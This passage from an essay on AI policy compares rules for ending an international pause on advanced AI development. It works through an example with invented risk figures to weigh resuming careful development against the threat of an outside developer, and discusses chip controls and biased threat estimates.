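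| Specified technical results | The pause continues until researchers meet the last two conditions, whatever the outsider does |
| Measured preparedness | The answer depends on the chosen measure, and members with good plans on paper may pass |
| Finke's two-stage agreement | The members vote on new conditions, and if they can't agree, they may extend the pause by two years or end it |
| Carlsmith's adjustable standard | The careful developers may continue to the next level if the danger from the outsider outweighs the benefit of waiting |

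Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe if the members resume carefully has fallen from 20% to 12%, and that another year of research would reduce it to 10.8%. If they wait, the outsider has a 10% chance of building a dangerous system during that year, which would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that resuming now would prevent this, and that delay has no other drawbacks.

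Resuming carefully now leaves a 12% risk. Waiting leaves

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 10.8% = 12.7%.

Resuming is therefore slightly safer, but waiting would be safer if the outsider's chance of success were below about 6%. If the members could reduce that chance to 3% by cutting off the outsider's supply of chips, waiting would leave a risk of 11.4%. In that case, they should extend the pause and use the time to stop the shipments.

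In this example, how the pause ends matters more than whether it ends this year. If it expired and the members started racing each other, the risk might return to 20%, far above either alternative. A fixed term with no plan for controlled development is therefore the worst rule here. The technical conditions and the expert council avoid the race but could leave the danger from outside unaddressed.

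No intelligence agency could reliably tell a 6% chance from a 10% one, so the estimate would be easy to skew. Developers who wanted to resume would describe the outsider as very close, while firms that profited from the pause would dismiss the threat. The members should get the estimate from the officials who track chips and data centres, and publish as much of the evidence as they safely can before voting.
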